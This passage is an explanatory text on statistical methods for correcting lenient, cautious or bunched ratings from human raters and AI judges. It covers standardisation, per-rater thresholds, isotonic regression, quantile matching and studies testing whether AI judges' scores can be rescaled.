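The correction works perfectly for the first two raters. But it removes the third rater's high average as if it were leniency, so responses that deserve a 4 end up at −1, below the middling responses at 0. Standardisation assumes that all raters saw comparable responses. This is reasonable if raters received responses at random, but not if one rater worked mainly on a strong model's answers and another on a weak model's. In that case, a many-facet Rasch model is a better choice, provided shared responses link the raters.

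When the same person scored both responses to a prompt, standardisation can't change which one scored higher. It only changes the size of the gap and how much that person's scores count in an average.

Standardisation also needs a fair number of ratings from each person. With ten ratings, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, and if all ten are 4s, it is zero and the formula fails because it divides by zero. A developer can reduce the problem by moving each rater's mean and standard deviation part of the way towards the pool's, especially for people with few ratings.

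### Giving each rater their own thresholds

Standardisation stretches the whole scale evenly, but a rater may use it unevenly, for example by giving 5s freely and 1s almost never. With separate thresholds for each rater, the developer can work out what each score from that rater usually means. The table shows this for the three raters from the threshold model. Each entry is the rater's average impression of the responses they gave that score, in standard deviations from the average response.

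| Rater | A 3 | A 4 | A 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0 | 0.92 | 1.94 |
| Central tendency | 0 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Lenient | −1.38 | −0.46 | 0.80 |

A 4 from the cautious rater indicates a better response than a 5 from the lenient one, so a developer who averaged the raw scores would rank the two responses in the wrong order.

Rare scores make the thresholds hard to estimate. The cautious rater gives a 5 to only about eight responses in a thousand, so a developer with 200 of this person's ratings would have only one or two 5s for estimating the top threshold. Jin and Wang's *ω* is less flexible but needs less data, because all of a rater's scores help to estimate one number.

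### Recalibrating against trusted scores

All of these corrections put raters on a common scale, but that scale will be too narrow if everyone was cautious. Fixing this requires anchors, which are responses with trusted scores. Even if the original raters are no longer available, experts can still score a few hundred responses from the dataset. The sample should include very good and very bad responses, because middling anchors can't show how the original raters scored the extremes.

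The developer can then recalibrate by replacing each score with an estimate of the trusted score. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits the best curve that never goes down, so a higher rating never gets a lower corrected score than a lower rating does. For the rater with a slope of 0.5, it replaces each rating with the average reference score of the responses that received it. Quantile matching instead makes the overall distribution of scores match the experts'. The rater's 2s are the lowest 30% of the scores, so each becomes a score typical of the experts' lowest 30%.

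| | Original | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's 2s become | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| The rater's 3s become | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The rater's 4s become | 4 | 4.67 | 5 |
| Slope | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Average squared error | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Isotonic regression gives the smallest error but leaves the scores somewhat compressed, because an average can't be as extreme as the best responses in it. Quantile matching restores the full range but increases the error. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses quantile matching for AI judges, on the grounds that their scores are ordered categories rather than exact measurements.

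Correcting ratings can noticeably compress their range. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three AI judges scored diagnoses more harshly than a panel of experts. The researchers corrected each judge using isotonic regression on about 330 expert scores. This removed the average difference and made the judges agree much more closely with one another, but it also narrowed the range, because it raised the scores and none could go above 5.

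Isotonic regression can also fit the trusted set too closely. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that this happened when the scores to be corrected took only a few different values, as bunched ratings do. A simpler curve with two parameters was the most reliable.

The trusted set should also resemble the rest of the data. In the example, responses worth a 4 were as common as responses worth a 5. If the full dataset had four times as many responses worth a 4 as worth a 5, this rater's 4s would be worth 4.33 on average instead of 4.67. If experts deliberately score extra responses from the ends of the scale, those responses should therefore get less weight when the curve is fitted.

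### Differences that no correction can restore

Recalibration raised all 30 of the rater's 4s to the same value, either 4.67 or 5, so the responses still tie even though 10 deserved a 4 and 20 deserved a 5. Any correction that uses only the score and the rater's identity has to treat two 4s from the same person alike. It cannot recover which response the rater preferred, because the ratings would be the same either way.

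If two 4s come from different raters, the developer can break the tie by learning how each person rates. A 4 from a cautious rater then counts as a higher score than a 4 from a lenient one.

When a rater gives two responses the same score, other information can break the tie. A second rater may have preferred one response, or the dataset may include separate scores for correctness and clarity. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recalibrates an AI judge's scores using response length as well as the scores themselves, which improved the ranking because the judge tended to favour long answers. Learned aggregation uses patterns in other people's ratings. These methods predict which response the rater would probably have preferred, and the prediction can be wrong.

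Recalibrating every score with the same increasing function does not change their order, so preference pairs derived from single ratings stay the same. Recalibration makes a difference when the developer averages scores from several raters, trains a regression reward model, applies a cut-off or adds the score to another reward.

### Can rescaling repair an AI judge?

Recalibration assumes that the judge orders responses roughly as people do and differs only in how it uses the scale. Choi and colleagues tested this assumption with the graded response model, a version of the threshold model. In their study, seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored summaries, dialogue, generated images and responses from HelpSteer2.

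The first phase needs no human ratings. Each judge scored the same items with the original prompt and with three slightly altered versions, which contained typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. The graded response model gave each version its own cut points but held each item's quality constant across versions. A judge passed if it used the scores in much the same way with every version, and if at least 70% of the variance in the quality estimates reflected differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

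No judge passed on every criterion. For the helpfulness of HelpSteer2 responses, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed both tests. For coherence, no judge reached the 70% mark. Passing shows only that a judge is consistent, so a judge that always preferred the longer answer could still pass.

The second phase compares the judges with people. One measure divides the gap in estimated quality between the items given a judge's highest score and those given its lowest by the same gap for people. For helpfulness, this ratio was between 1.58 and 1.86 for all seven judges, so they seem to have reserved their end scores for more extreme responses than people did, as raters with central tendency would. In the threshold model, the cautious rater would have a ratio of about 1.4 relative to the even-handed one. However, a judge that repeats itself across four nearly identical prompts could also have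 a high ratio, because the statistical model treats the repetition as precision and spreads its estimates further apart.

Choi and colleagues then checked whether each judge's estimates of quality rose with the human scores. For the coherence of summaries, every judge's estimates rose steadily. Choi and colleagues think rescaling might partly correct differences of this kind, though they did not try it. For the quality of edited images, the estimates sometimes levelled off or fell as the human scores rose. The judges may have been assessing something else, in which case rescaling their scores with an increasing curve would not correct the problem.

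Changing the scale sometimes helped more. When the judges rated how natural a line of dialogue sounded, their reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. Developers can't change the scale of human ratings they have already collected, but they can usually run an AI judge again with a new one.

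Rescaling helps least when a judge gives almost everything the same score. In Lyu and Thompson's study, Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every response an 8 on the nine-point scale, while the workers' average was about 7. Isotonic regression in effect turned the 8s into 7s, which corrected Llama's average, but the many responses it had scored equally remained tied.

Lyu and Thompson also show why a successful recalibration can be misleading. They adjusted the judges' scores to estimate the share of responses that workers would accept, and the overall estimate was at most 0.1 percentage points off. But they did about as well by taking the acceptance rate from the workers' ratings and ignoring the judges. A developer who recalibrates a judge should therefore compare it with a constant, and check how often it separates two responses to the same prompt. If it rarely does, the expected score may show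 differences that the written scores don't. If the expected score doesn't separate the responses either, the developer needs a different judge or clearer criteria.
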